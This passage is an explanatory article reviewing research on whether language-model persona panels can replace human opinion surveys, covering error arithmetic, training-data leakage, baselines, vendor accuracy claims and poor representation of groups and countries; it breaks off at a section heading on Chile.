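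No measure of distance shows the direction of an error. Huang and Lee found Wasserstein distances of 0.67 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.56 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a five-option question about whether vaccines are safe. All of GPT-5.4-mini's simulated respondents agreed that they are, though 30% of real respondents did not. With Claude, 34% of simulated respondents disagreed, compared with only 4% of real respondents.

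### How many interviews is a panel worth?

An estimate's error has two parts. If the true share is p, a panel of n personas has an expected squared error of roughly

bias² + p(1 − p) ÷ n.

The second term is sampling error, which shrinks as n grows, while the first term doesn't contain n. Suppose the public is evenly split and the personas, however many there are, lean 6 points towards yes. Then p(1 − p) is 0.25 and the squared bias is 0.06² = 0.0036.

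| Personas | Squared sampling error | Squared bias | Typical total error | Random interviews with the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.0036 | 7.8 points | 41 |
| 1,000 | 0.00025 | 0.0036 | 6.2 points | 65 |
| 10,000 | 0.000025 | 0.0036 | 6.0 points | 69 |

The last column is 0.25 divided by the total squared error. It cannot exceed 0.25 ÷ 0.0036, which is about 69, so a million personas with this bias are about as accurate as 69 interviews with randomly chosen people. Halving the bias to 3 points would raise the limit to 278. Effort spent reducing bias therefore improves accuracy much more than effort spent adding personas.

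Nobody knows the bias on a new question in advance. Researchers can estimate it with a small human survey, or they can measure how large the errors usually are on questions whose answers they already have. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the second method, with sixteen models and 961 questions from seven survey programmes. It applies the calculation above to many questions at once, dividing the average variance of a single person's answer by the model's average squared error. By this measure, the models were as accurate as random samples of between 6 and 23 people, depending on the model. On 250 newer poll questions, mostly from the United States and Western Europe, the range was 7 to 49.

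These models mostly estimated percentages for a whole population, without personas, but simulating sixteen personas did not consistently improve accuracy. The errors also varied widely between questions. The best model was more accurate than 23 respondents on three questions out of four, but half of its squared error came from the worst tenth of questions. A buyer who cares about a single question can't tell beforehand whether the model will do badly on it.

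An earlier method, in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025), sets the number of simulated answers so that the margin of error computed from them is wide enough to include the true population value at the stated rate. Bang and colleagues found that models are worth roughly half as many human respondents by this method as by their own, so the exact number depends on the definition.

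### Keeping the answers out of the test

A test means little if the model has already seen the answers. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes leakage as any feature of an evaluation that lets a model use information it should not have. With surveys, this usually happens when published results end up in the training data. Bang and colleagues found a probable sign of leakage on the General Social Survey, where Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents, compared with between 13 and 79 on the other six programmes. Models generally do better on American opinion, but that hardly seems enough to explain such a large gap on one of the country's most widely cited surveys.

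One way to keep a model from remembering the answers is to test it on unpublished questions. In December 2025 Verasight invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, which it then put to 2,000 American adults, according to Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*. The model may still have seen polls on similar subjects, but a buyer wants a panel that can work from similar questions.

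Another remedy is to test on results from after the model's training cutoff. All 250 of the newer questions that Bang and colleagues used came from polls conducted between 1 October and 6 November 2026, after every model in the study had been trained, and the models answered without web search. Both conditions matter because a model that has seen the results, or can look them up, could repeat them instead of simulating respondents. Limiting only the information given to the personas does not meet the first condition. In the Dutch study, Jia and colleagues gave their personas only information from before 2023, but the models were much newer, so the test does not rule out that they had learned something about the later results.

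A recent survey question can still be easy to predict, because public opinion often moves slowly. A model trained on last year's results can do well on this year's just by repeating them. To show that a panel can detect change, a tester needs questions on which opinion moved.

Leakage can also come through the researcher. Someone who tries thirty prompts and reports the one closest to the poll has used the poll to choose the panel, so the match will look better than it should. To avoid this, a researcher can freeze the prompts, model and weights and deposit the estimates before fieldwork begins. Bang and colleagues did part of this by fixing their procedure and running it once on two weekly poll reports they had set aside. The models were worth 12 to 33 respondents. Elections make freezing easy to verify because nobody knows the result when the forecasts are submitted, and the 2026 Senate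 races provided a test of this kind.

### What a panel has to beat

An error of five points might be impressive or useless, depending on what a cheaper method would have achieved. Four comparisons are worth making.

The simplest baseline for a persona panel is the same model with no persona. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni, 2026) compared two open models with and without personas on more than 70,000 answers from Americans in the World Values Survey. Personas didn't clearly improve the match overall and often made it worse. Jia and colleagues found that personas greatly improved the match between answer distributions, but their baseline had the model choose one answer 500 times, which tends to overrepresent the most popular option. Asking the model directly for percentages is a fairer baseline, and a persona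 panel that can't beat it is hardly worth the extra work.

Another benchmark is the last human poll on the same question. For 44 questions that a weekly American poll repeated within five weeks, Bang and colleagues found that the earlier result predicted the later one as well as a survey of 286 people would. Language models given no real answers did only as well as a survey of 18 to 86 people. The persona panel tested by Morris and colleagues came close on Trump's approval and on which party voters prefer for Congress, where it missed by 1.8 points, but pollsters ask both questions so often that a recent answer is always available. On newer or less familiar questions, where there may be no earlier poll to use, the panel was off by as much as 12.8 points.

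A simple demographic regression is harder to beat than it sounds. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had four models use people's demographics to predict their answers to American and international surveys. They compared the models with methods that included a lookup table, which returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On the American questions, the best models only tied with the table. On the international ones, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline.

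The comparison favors the regression and the table, which, unlike the language models, learned from human answers to the question being tested. A new question has no such answers to fit a regression to. A panel that loses to a regression could therefore still be useful for new questions, but the loss weakens the case for simulating questions that an existing survey already covers.

Finally, a second human sample shows how much disagreement to expect from sampling alone. If 1,000 random people answer an evenly split question, their result will be about 1.3 points from the truth on average, so even a perfect panel would seem slightly off compared with them. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports such a "human floor" beside its simulated results, so readers can see how much of the simulation's error is avoidable.

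Human samples can also be biased. Commenting on Pew's finding that simulated and real samples differed, Recht wonders which one is right and whether to trust the online panel. The question is reasonable, and it limits what any of these tests can establish. Election polls can eventually be checked against a vote count, but no such count exists for opinions on vaccines. If a persona panel matches a good poll, that shows it can predict the poll. Whether the result also counts as a measurement of opinion then depends on whether the poll measured opinion.

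Agreement between models is no substitute for a second human sample. When the best model in Bang and colleagues' study missed by more than five points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time.

### Checks to run before paying for a survey

Full validation can cost as much as the survey the panel was meant to replace. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) proposes two cheaper checks that can expose a bad simulation early. In its fact-checking example, models rated 160 claims for potential harm to particular groups on a six-point scale, answering as a man, as a woman and as an average person.

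The first check is logical consistency. If men rate a claim 2 and women rate it 4, the average person's rating can't be 5, whatever the mix of men and women. The weak version requires the average to fall between the two groups' ratings on a set proportion of claims. The strong version requires a single mix that fits every claim in a topic. For example, an average of 2.5 on the claim above implies that three-quarters of the public are men. If the average on the next claim implies one-tenth, the model's ratings don't describe one consistent public.

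The models did badly on both tests. The researchers tried 96 combinations of model, prompt and topic, covering four divisive topics. Only 12 passed the weak test when the average had to fall in range on 80% of claims, and 2 passed when it had to do so on 90%. In the strong test, 19 of the 96 had any mix that worked.

A persona panel that combines the answers of men and women will pass this check automatically, because a weighted average always lies between the numbers that go into it. The panel's builder can still use the check by asking the model directly for the whole public's answer and comparing it with the panel's result. If the two differ greatly, at least one is wrong, and the builder can discover this without human data.

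The second check is whether the gaps between groups match what people who know the subject expect. Men and women should agree that a claim such as "A circle is round" is harmless, and should differ on claims about abortion. None of the nine models met both expectations. The researchers also collected about 1,600 human ratings for comparison. The older GPT-3.5 models tended to produce false disagreement on uncontroversial topics, while newer models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, mostly understated real disagreement on divisive topics.

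After training on human ratings of 40 claims, GPT-3.5 passed every test of the gap between men and women, but it passed the strong consistency test on only a quarter of topics. In a 2025 version of the paper, Neumann and colleagues also checked whether the same prompt gives stable answers after the developer updates the model. Between two versions of GPT-3.5 released five months apart, men's simulated ratings of claims about Black Americans moved by about two points out of six, so a panel validated on one version would have needed testing again on the next.

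These checks can only rule a panel out. If every persona leaned ten points towards yes, the averages would still be consistent and the gaps between groups could still look sensible, and only a comparison with human answers would reveal the error.

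## How close do persona panels come to real polls of the whole public?

The study that made silicon samples popular had encouraging results on votes. Argyle and colleagues turned election-survey respondents into short self-descriptions and had GPT-3 complete each one with a presidential vote. In 2012 the model gave Mitt Romney 39% of the vote, against 40% among the real respondents. It gave Donald Trump 43% in 2016, against a real 48%, and 47% in 2020, against a real 41%. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it can't have memorised the 2020 result. But the descriptions included each person's party and ideology, which made the votes easier to predict because most Americans vote for their own party.

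Argyle and colleagues looked for algorithmic fidelity, their term for how closely a model's links between ideas, attitudes and backgrounds match those in real groups of people. They proposed four criteria. People should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones. The answers should also fit the persona's background, follow naturally from the prompt, and show the same relationships between attitudes and traits as human answers do. A model could meet all four and still get a poll's overall result wrong, so the vote totals were useful additional evidence.

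Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, had ChatGPT answer as respondents from the same election study and rate their warmth towards eleven social and political groups. The average ratings were close to the real ones, but they varied too little, their links to people's backgrounds were often wrong, and the same prompt gave noticeably different results three months later. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *Structural Consistency of Silicon Samples Generated by Large Language Models*, found that the accuracy of GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 on abortion and unauthorised immigration changed with how finely the researchers divided the population.

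### A familiar question and a new one

These studies used surveys that were already public. Verasight ran its own, so it could ask questions that could not have been in any model's training data. The company sells human surveys and so benefits when persona panels look bad, but it publishes its prompts and reports some tests that the panels passed.

*Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) built personas from 1,500 American adults whom Verasight had interviewed in June 2025. Each persona listed one person's age, gender, race, education, income, state, ideology and party. OpenAI's models picked one answer per persona, and Morris weighted the simulated and human answers the same way. The average error ranged from 4 to 23 points, depending on the model. GPT-4o-mini was the most accurate, ahead of the newer o3 and GPT-5.

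Even the best model somewhat overstated President Trump's net disapproval, at 21 points instead of 13. It had 39% of Americans approving of him and 60% disapproving, while the human figures were 42% and 55%. Almost no persona answered "Don't know", which 3% of people chose. The model also put roughly one person in five on the wrong side of the question, and its overall percentages were as close as they were partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

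The new question asked whether to limit cities' power to pass zoning rules that block dense housing. The proposal came from the "Abundance Agenda", a housing and infrastructure programme that Democrats were debating.

| | People | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Limit local zoning rules | 28% | 59% |
| Keep them unchanged | 43% | 41% |
| Don't know | 29% | 0% |

The panel put the wrong side ahead, and leaving out undecided people doesn't change that. Only 39% of people with an opinion wanted limits, 20 points below the panel's figure. A client who relied on the panel would have thought the proposal was popular, when most people either opposed it or had no view.

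### Does more information about each person help?

Morris, Leff and Enns (2025), in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, tried the obvious improvements on another 1,500 interviews. They told the model to reason step by step and added official records of whether each person had voted in a 2024 primary and in the general election. One version also included the person's own answer to a question about Trump's tariffs. They compared four set-ups, two using GPT-5, on three questions.

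All three new set-ups did worse than the original on Trump's approval, and the one with the most information did worst. The best set-up came within a point of the human result on which party people would vote for in Congress. The third question asked whether most undocumented immigrants should get a path to legal status or be deported, and GPT-5 with all the extra information missed by 11.3 points. The tariff answers helped the model match individuals but didn't improve the totals. The researchers suspect the model was putting undecided people on the wrong side.

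The immigration error looks almost three times as large as the original panel's error of about 4 points on Trump's approval, but the approval question had five options and the immigration question only two, so the share of misplaced answers was about the same. However, about half of the misplaced approval answers were wrong only in choosing between "strongly" and "somewhat", while every misplaced immigration answer was on the wrong side.

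Choosing a set-up is a harder problem. A different set-up was most accurate on each question, and the one that did best on Congress did worst on Trump's approval. Tuning a panel to reproduce an election result could therefore have made it worse at measuring the president's popularity. Similarly, Morris had earlier found that showing the model fifty real respondents' answers to the target question raised the average error from 4 points to 6.

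### Questions chosen by other people

Verasight had chosen the questions for its earlier tests itself, but for its January 2026 report it used questions submitted by outsiders. It compared the answers of its 2,000 respondents with those of matching personas run on GPT-5.2. The personas now included each person's 2024 vote. The average error on the 52 single-answer questions was 14.5 points, ranging from 12.1 on politics to 23.4 on health care.

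Those 52 questions had 305 answer options, or nearly six each. With that many options, an average error of 14.5 points per option means about 42% of the panel's answers would have to move to a different option to match the real polls.

Three questions from Verasight's tables show what went wrong. The last column gives the error that would result from assuming every answer was equally popular.

| Question | People's top answer | Personas' top answer | Panel's average error | Error from an equal split |
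|---|---|---|---|---|
| How important is an undergraduate degree in today's job market? | Somewhat important (43%) | Somewhat important (100%) | 23 points | 10 points |
| How often was it easy to get the health care you needed? | Always (43%) | Sometimes (60%) | 25 points | 14 points |
| How often do you unplug from all devices for an hour? | Rarely (26%) | A few times a month (53%) | 20 points | 5 points |

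The equal split, which needs no model, does better on all three. On the first question, the model correctly identified the most common answer, "somewhat important", but gave it for every persona, regardless of age or income. It did so because that answer is a sensible guess for almost anyone and the prompt asked for one answer per persona.

Morris and Leff instead infer that the model moves towards an even split when it is unsure. Their evidence is that, across all the questions, each extra point of human support for an answer added only 0.82 points to the panel's figure. But on the degree question, the model did the opposite. Confident guesses that are often wrong would also bring that increase below one point, because the panel would give too much support to unpopular answers and too little to popular ones.

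The personas did so badly on questions that allowed several answers that the report leaves those questions out of its averages. One asked which animals people thought they could beat in an unarmed fight, from a rat to a velociraptor. Across all the questions of this type, the personas never chose 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40% of people had picked. The prompt may have made the results worse, since it told the model to predict reactions to "a political survey" even when the question was about fighting animals.

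### Pew's test of digital twins

Pew Research Center reached a similar verdict in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., September 2026), which tested whether digital twins could duplicate the results of high-quality polls. It concludes that surveys of digital twins do a poor job of estimating public opinion. As in the Verasight tables, the twins sometimes gave nearly unanimous answers when the public was divided. The results also changed with the AI model, and the errors were especially large for Republicans and Black adults. Morris had found a similar error for Black adults in 2025, when 85% of Verasight's simulated Black respondents disapproved of Trump, compared with 70% of the real ones.

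Pew, like Verasight, has no incentive to find the best possible persona panel. It runs a human panel, and *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (Deane, 2026) commits it to having "real people, not machines" answer its surveys. But a biased choice of test would not easily explain why personas gave unanimous answers to questions that divide the public, and researchers who don't run human panels have found the same tendency.

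### Asking for one answer or for percentages

*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) is by Harvard researchers who don't sell surveys. They took 84 questions on political issues from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey of about 60,000 Americans, and divided the public into twenty groups by ideology, gender and race. They had GPT-4o-mini predict each group's answers in two ways. In one, the model simulated twenty individuals from the group, who each gave a reason and picked an answer. In the other, it estimated in a single response the percentage of the group that would choose each option.

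Asking for percentages matched the human answers more closely than simulating individuals did in 77% of the 1,680 combinations of group and question. It also brought the estimate of the group's average opinion closer to the real one, by about a tenth of the length of the scale. The simulated individuals agreed with one another far too much, while the stated percentages were about as spread out as the human answers, or slightly more so. Asking for percentages also costs much less, because it takes one request instead of twenty.

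Much of the error in the early Verasight reports may therefore come from forcing each persona to choose. The simulated individuals in the Harvard test had only three traits each, so the comparison doesn't show that detailed personas are useless. It does suggest that a buyer should ask how a panel collects its answers before asking how many personas it has.

Gong and colleagues also found that they could estimate the percentage method's errors in advance from the question and the group, and they checked this on questions they had kept out of the calculation. If this holds up on other surveys, it would be more useful than a modest gain in accuracy, because buyers otherwise have little idea which of their questions a panel will get wrong.

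But the researchers had removed questions about personal experience and factual knowledge, so the result applies to political attitudes, where models do best. There is also some risk of leakage, because the survey came out in March 2023 and the model's training data runs to October of that year. Gong and colleagues think it unlikely that the training data included breakdowns by group, but they can't rule it out.

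### A seller's 3.3 points

Companies that sell persona panels report much smaller errors. StatSocial's *The proof behind the panel* (2026) advertises an average error of 3.3 points across more than 40 studies, compared with 5 to 6 points for opt-in panels and 1 to 3 for probability-based ones. StatSocial says it builds its digital twins from the observed behaviour and interests of more than 150 million American adults. In its best-known test, the twins came within 0.7 points of both candidates' shares of the 2024 popular vote.

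None of this passes the leakage standard. The benchmarks are published figures from Pew, Gallup, Nielsen, the Census Bureau and others, which a language model is likely to have read. The document doesn't name the model, its training cutoff or the dates of the tests. The 2024 vote was public after that November, so a match made later would prove very little, and the document doesn't claim that the twins made their prediction beforehand. Being within 0.7 points also makes the result look slightly better than it was, because the twins had Trump ahead by 0.1 points and he won by 1.5.

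StatSocial's 3.3-point error is hard to compare with the 5 to 6 points for opt-in human panels. Pew Research Center (2023) scored human panels against benchmarks that included the official vote count, while StatSocial's benchmarks include other organisations' polls, which have errors of their own. A fair comparison would also require both to have faced the same questions with the same number of options, and StatSocial doesn't show that they did.

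A separate StatSocial article, *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?*, credits the accuracy to what each twin is "grounded in", meaning real behaviour instead of population averages. That may be right, but in the best public test of the idea, Lee and colleagues' personas built from shopping histories and film reviews did worse than a single demographic label. StatSocial may have better data on each person, and could settle the matter by publishing its predictions before the human results exist.

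### Why some topics come out better

Verasight's January 2026 results show most clearly which questions are easy and which are hard for personas. The personas' average error was 2.5 points on whether it is acceptable to restrict Black Lives Matter protests and 3.4 on whether capitalism works for the average American. It was 33 points on whether employers respect online degrees as much as traditional ones, 30 on people's experiences of inadequate medical care, and 27 on whether customer service is getting better or worse. An earlier Verasight report on brand awareness and product testing found much larger errors than Verasight's political reports had.

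Morris and Leff think a persona panel can come close to a real poll only if the model has absorbed information about how different groups feel, which is more likely for politics than for coffee habits. They think people's answers must also follow the traits in the profile, as they do when Democrats and Republicans disagree.

The second condition matters especially when each persona gives only its most likely answer, which pushes every group towards unanimity. Suppose 80% of one party and 20% of an equally large one would say yes to a question. The panel shows 100% and 0%, but the errors cancel and the overall figure of 50% is correct. If 60% of both parties would say yes, the same panel shows 100% and is off by 40 points. A panel can therefore match polls on partisan questions and still be far off on others.

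Asking for percentages should remove this fault, but it won't make up for what the model doesn't know. Morris and colleagues later asked their digital-twin panel for probabilities, and it still did much worse on less familiar questions than on the most polled ones.

Health care shows how a model answers when a persona's profile lacks the relevant information. Verasight's personas had an income but no medical history. Among real people, 40% of those earning under $50,000 said it was always easy to get the care they needed, as did 50% of those earning over $150,000. No persona answered "always". Every persona in the lowest income group answered "sometimes", and 96% of those in the highest answered "usually". The model exaggerated the weak link between income and access to care, and greatly underestimated how satisfied people are. Satisfied patients probably write less about their doctors than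 dissatisfied ones do, so the model's training text may have overrepresented bad experiences.

The same reasoning may explain the missing "Don't know" answers. People with no opinion on zoning seldom write about it, so a model trained on written text has few examples of such people to learn from.

Two cases show that topic is only a rough guide to accuracy. The personas came within 3.8 points on whether people would like to visit an imaginary "Trump Land" theme park. Pollsters rarely ask about such things, so a strong link to party can apparently make up for a lack of earlier polls. On immigration, which is both heavily polled and sharply partisan, GPT-5 missed by 11.3 points even though it had each person's party, ideology and view of Trump's tariffs.

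## Which groups and countries do persona panels represent badly?

Pew's digital twins had their largest errors on Republicans and Black adults. A persona panel can misrepresent a group in three ways. The bank may leave out some of the group's members. It may include them, but the model's answers may follow a stereotype of the group. Or the model may have little information about the group because its members wrote very little of the training text.

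Weighting can repair only the damage from missing people. Take one group, and let m be the fraction of its members that the bank leaves out. The panel's error for the group is then

(personas' yes share − included people's yes share) + m × (included people's yes share − missing people's yes share).

Suppose a persona bank built from social media posts covers only two-thirds of older people without a degree, because the other third never post. If 60% of those who post support a policy and 30% of the rest do, support in the whole group is 50%. Even if the personas perfectly matched the people they describe, they would report 60%. The 10-point error is the missing third multiplied by the 30-point gap between those who post and those who don't.

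Poststratification can make up for having too few older non-graduates in a persona bank, but only if the ones included resemble the ones left out. It doesn't correct errors that come from the model's stereotypes about the group or its lack of information about them.

### People missing from the bank

NVIDIA publishes a bank of about a million synthetic South Korean personas whose demographics match official statistics, but none are under 19. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, used it to simulate the Korea Media Panel Survey, an official survey of household members aged 6 and over. Their youngest comparison group was people aged 10 to 19, so the 19-year-old personas represented the whole group and were weighted as such.

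When Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash answered as the personas, the average error for this group was 22.7 points. The error fell to 12.6 when Kim and Cho compared the personas with only the 75 real respondents who were 19. Nearly half of the original error therefore came from using 19-year-old personas to represent children as young as 10, though 75 people are too few for a precise figure.

Some gaps in a persona bank can be harder to spot than a missing age range. A bank that copies a survey's respondents also lacks the groups the survey left out, and even good surveys leave some out. For example, Chile's CEP survey, which researchers have also turned into personas, doesn't cover Easter Island and a few other remote places.

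Asking a language model which groups a survey is likely to miss doesn't seem to help much. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) compares a model's ranking of the groups that an online survey after a hurricane would probably under-represent with the gaps in a real sample surveyed after Hurricane Milton. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The model correctly put Hispanic people near the top, but it put Black people first, although their share of the sample was within one percentage point of their share of the population. The largest mismatches were for people with disabilities (29% of the sample, 14% of the population) and people with high incomes (10.5% of the sample, 15% of the population).

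Even when a panel covers every demographic group, the model can cause large errors. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at the Korean university KAIST, used 640 personas from the NVIDIA bank, four for every combination of sex, age band, education and region. On four environmental questions, the personas' answers differed from a national survey's by an average of 25.0 points across demographic groups. Weighting the personas to match the survey's mix of people reduced the difference to 24.2 points.

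### Speaking as a group, or about it

Researchers knew early on that models matched some groups better than others. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the models' answers with those of the American public and 60 groups within it, and scored how closely they matched. The score is 1 minus the Wasserstein distance divided by its largest possible value, averaged over the questions. On a five-option question the largest possible distance is 4, so a distance of 0.40 gives a score of 0.90.

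Without a persona, every model's opinions were further from the public's than those of any of the 60 groups were. Most were about as far from the public's as Democrats' and Republicans' opinions on climate change are from each other. Models trained on people's ratings of their answers were often further away than models that weren't, and the ones from OpenAI were closer to liberal, educated and well-off people. In the answers of one of these, text-davinci-003, Joe Biden's approval rating was above 99%. All nine models matched people over 65, widowed people and Mormons poorly. OpenAI had reported that almost none of the people who rated answers for an earlier model were over 65, which may partly explain the poor match.

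Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually brought its answers a little closer to that group's. Santurkar and colleagues tested this with 22 groups on 500 contentious questions, describing each group in three ways and keeping whichever worked best. Most models improved by a similar amount for every group, so the gaps between well-matched and badly matched groups remained. The models are now very old, and their answers were read from internal probabilities, a method that later work found makes models look worse than they are. The study is therefore better evidence that the gaps exist than of how large they are today.

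Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, give an explanation that depends less on the particular model. People seldom state their race or disability when they write online, so text that mentions an identity is often about the group and may have been written by outsiders. A model told to speak as a member may then imitate what outsiders say about the group. Training also rewards a model for producing the most likely text, which favours typical members of a group over unusual ones.

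One study tested whether language models' answers for a group are closer to those of its real members or to outsiders' imitations. It covered 16 American identities, with 3,200 human participants and four models from 2023. Some participants wrote about what life in America is like for their own group and gave their views on political issues, while others wrote as if they belonged to a group that wasn't theirs. The study compared each model's answers with both sets using six measures of similarity.

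On the question about life in America, the models were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 of 24 for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. One explanation for the result for White people is that White Americans rarely mention being White, so much of the text that does mention it comes from others. On political questions, the problem was smaller for White people, but it persisted for the other two groups and also appeared for women and Generation Z. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border.

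The models' answers were also less varied than people's on almost every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-4 typically covered only three points on a five-point scale. This comparison is rough, because people rated their own answers and GPT-3.5 rated the models'. In written answers, the models kept describing non-binary people as struggling to have their pronouns respected, while real non-binary participants explained that not all of them use "they". Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, didn't fix the lack of variety. GPT-4 used as many unusual phrases as people did only at temperatures where it wrote gibberish.

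Replacing a label with a name helped somewhat. Answers from a model prompted as "Darnell Pierre" were often closer to what Black men wrote than answers from one prompted as "a Black man", probably because names appear next to text that people write themselves. Names can't help with traits they don't reveal, such as impaired vision.

### Black Republicans and the pull of party

Models seem to rely on party more than on any other trait. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) tested this in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, an unfinished working draft. They used data from more than 17,000 respondents to the 2021 Cooperative Election Study and its 30 policy questions on abortion, the environment, guns and policing, health care, immigration and trade. They ran about thirty models, from ones small enough for a laptop to commercial ones such as Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 mini.

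Claude 3 Haiku predicted individuals' answers best, getting 72% right and making about a third fewer mistakes than always giving the majority's answer would. Larger models generally did better than small ones. For overall support, the average error ranged from 8 points with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 24 with the worst small model. All the models had larger errors for Republicans than for Democrats. GPT-4.1 nano, for example, had a median error of 8 points for Democrats and 24 for Republicans.

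Shor and colleagues then compared the weight of each trait in real and simulated answers. On every issue, the simulated answers depended far more on party than the real ones did, and there was much less evidence that the models properly used anything else in the profile. Kim and Cho report a similar result from the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, in which models overestimated how well identity predicts attitudes in American and international surveys.

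This should cause particular trouble for people whose traits point in different directions politically, such as Black Republicans. Shor and colleagues published a breakdown by race and party for one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo:

| Group | People in the survey | Average error | Questions with the majority on the right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17,673 | 10 points | 80% |
| White Democrats | 4,652 | 17 points | 90% |
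| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 21 points | 90% |
| White independents | 3,803 | 17 points | 67% |
| Black independents | 514 | 19 points | 83% |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29 points | 83% |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 27 points | 50% |

The error for everyone is smaller than for any group because errors in opposite directions cancel. Shor and colleagues conclude that performance falls substantially for less common groups. The last column supports this, since the model identified the side most Black Republicans took only half the time. The average error doesn't support it, because it was slightly larger for White Republicans, one of the biggest groups in the table. Much of the error for Black Republicans therefore seems to come from their being Republicans. Chance also plays a part, because a sample of 121 Black Republicans has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the survey itself could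 show the wrong majority on a closely divided question. But chance can't account for an average error of 27 points.

### The same facts in a different order

Shor and colleagues also tested whether the order of the facts in a profile matters. They took 200 respondents, shuffled the demographic and political facts in the prompts 100 times without changing the wording, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer all 30 questions after each shuffle. On 13 of the 30 questions, the highest and lowest results were at least 10 percentage points apart. For example, the share of simulated respondents who would allow abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life was 21% under one order and 41% under another.

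Those are the most extreme results out of 100, so a typical shuffle changed the answers much less. The standard deviation across shuffles was 4.0 points on the abortion question and about 2 on most questions. Shor and colleagues didn't rerun the same order, so it's unclear how much of the movement came from randomness in the model.

If the order had no effect and the model answered independently for each of the 200 people every time, random variation could produce a standard deviation of at most √(0.306 × 0.694 ÷ 200), or 3.3 points, on the abortion question, where average support was 30.6%. The actual standard deviation was higher, and three other questions also exceeded their corresponding limits, so the order almost certainly mattered on those four. On the rest, random variation could in principle explain the movement.

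GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model and newer ones may be more consistent, but a panel's builder can easily run the test. Human pollsters don't have this problem, because a respondent's age and party don't come in any order.

### South Korea

Kim and Cho used Gemini and EXAONE, a model from the Korean company LG, to generate answers in Korean for about 8,000 personas, and compared them with the Korea Media Panel Survey. Eight of the questions asked whether the person used things like generative AI, streaming video and social networks. After poststratification by age and sex, the average error against the 2024 survey was 17.0 points for Gemini and 13.8 for EXAONE. Against the 2025 survey, it was 19.4 and 15.2. Giving every age and sex group the national average would have been more accurate, missing the 2025 group figures by 12.0 points.

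Gemini underestimated older Koreans' use of digital media. Its estimate of streaming video use among people in their sixties was 64 percentage points too low. In the survey, 77% to 95% of streaming users in every age group watched short videos in 2025, but use among Gemini's personas fell steeply with age. EXAONE, a model built in Korea, didn't reproduce this stereotype and was somewhat more accurate overall, but its personas answered yes too often. For example, it overestimated social network use among women over 70 by 42 points.

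Some of the models' apparent errors about Koreans may come from the wording of a question. The survey calls short videos a "short-form OTT service", and Koreans associate "OTT" with subscriptions such as Netflix. For a subsample of personas, Kim and Cho replaced the term with the names YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and TikTok. Short-video use rose from 32% to 77% with Gemini and from 53% to 81% with EXAONE, compared with 70% among the survey's streaming users. The new wording was not tested on people, so it is unclear how much their answers would have changed. The wording also can't explain why older personas used streaming and social networks too little.

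Jang and colleagues used the same persona bank to study policy opinions, so the two Korean studies share any faults in the bank. They asked their 640 personas eight questions from two national surveys, each reduced to a choice between two positions, such as putting the environment or economic growth first. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol answered as the personas, the average gap between personas and people was 29 points across demographic groups. All or nearly all of the personas preferred flexible work to higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61% of people.

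The panel did not reliably show which groups were more supportive than others. The personas got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons between groups and wrong in 51, with 10 ties. In the 39 comparisons where real people differed by more than five points, the personas were right 14 times and wrong 19 times. Only 32% of personas aged 60 and over preferred stricter penalties to voluntary efforts for protecting the environment, the lowest share of any age group. Among real people of that age, the share was 53%, slightly higher than among people in their twenties.

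Giving the personas a full life story didn't improve on four demographic traits. The average gap per question was 41 points with no persona, 39 with a generic Korean citizen, 30 with four demographic traits and 31 with a full life story. Five other models had gaps of 23 to 31 points, and none got the direction of group differences right in more than half of the comparisons.

When Jang and colleagues asked 256 American personas five questions from Pew's surveys, GPT-6 Sol's average gap was 33 points, about the same as in South Korea. The Korean results therefore may not mean that models know too little about the country. One reason for the similar gaps may be that each persona had to choose one position. This format pushes groups towards unanimity in any country, and could hide any difference in what the model knows about the two. Chen and colleagues did find models much weaker on international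 questions than on American ones. The Korean personas also had no party affiliation, the trait that models use most.

Jang and colleagues' other test suggests that party does matter. They built personas from the records of 498 people who were asked in a 2017 survey about finishing two nuclear reactors. These records included party. When groups differed by more than five points, the models usually identified the more supportive one, but their estimates of the groups' support were off by 10 to 32 points. Among people who took a side, 57% wanted construction to resume, while the six models' estimates ranged from 29% to 89%.

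### Chile, and four countries at once

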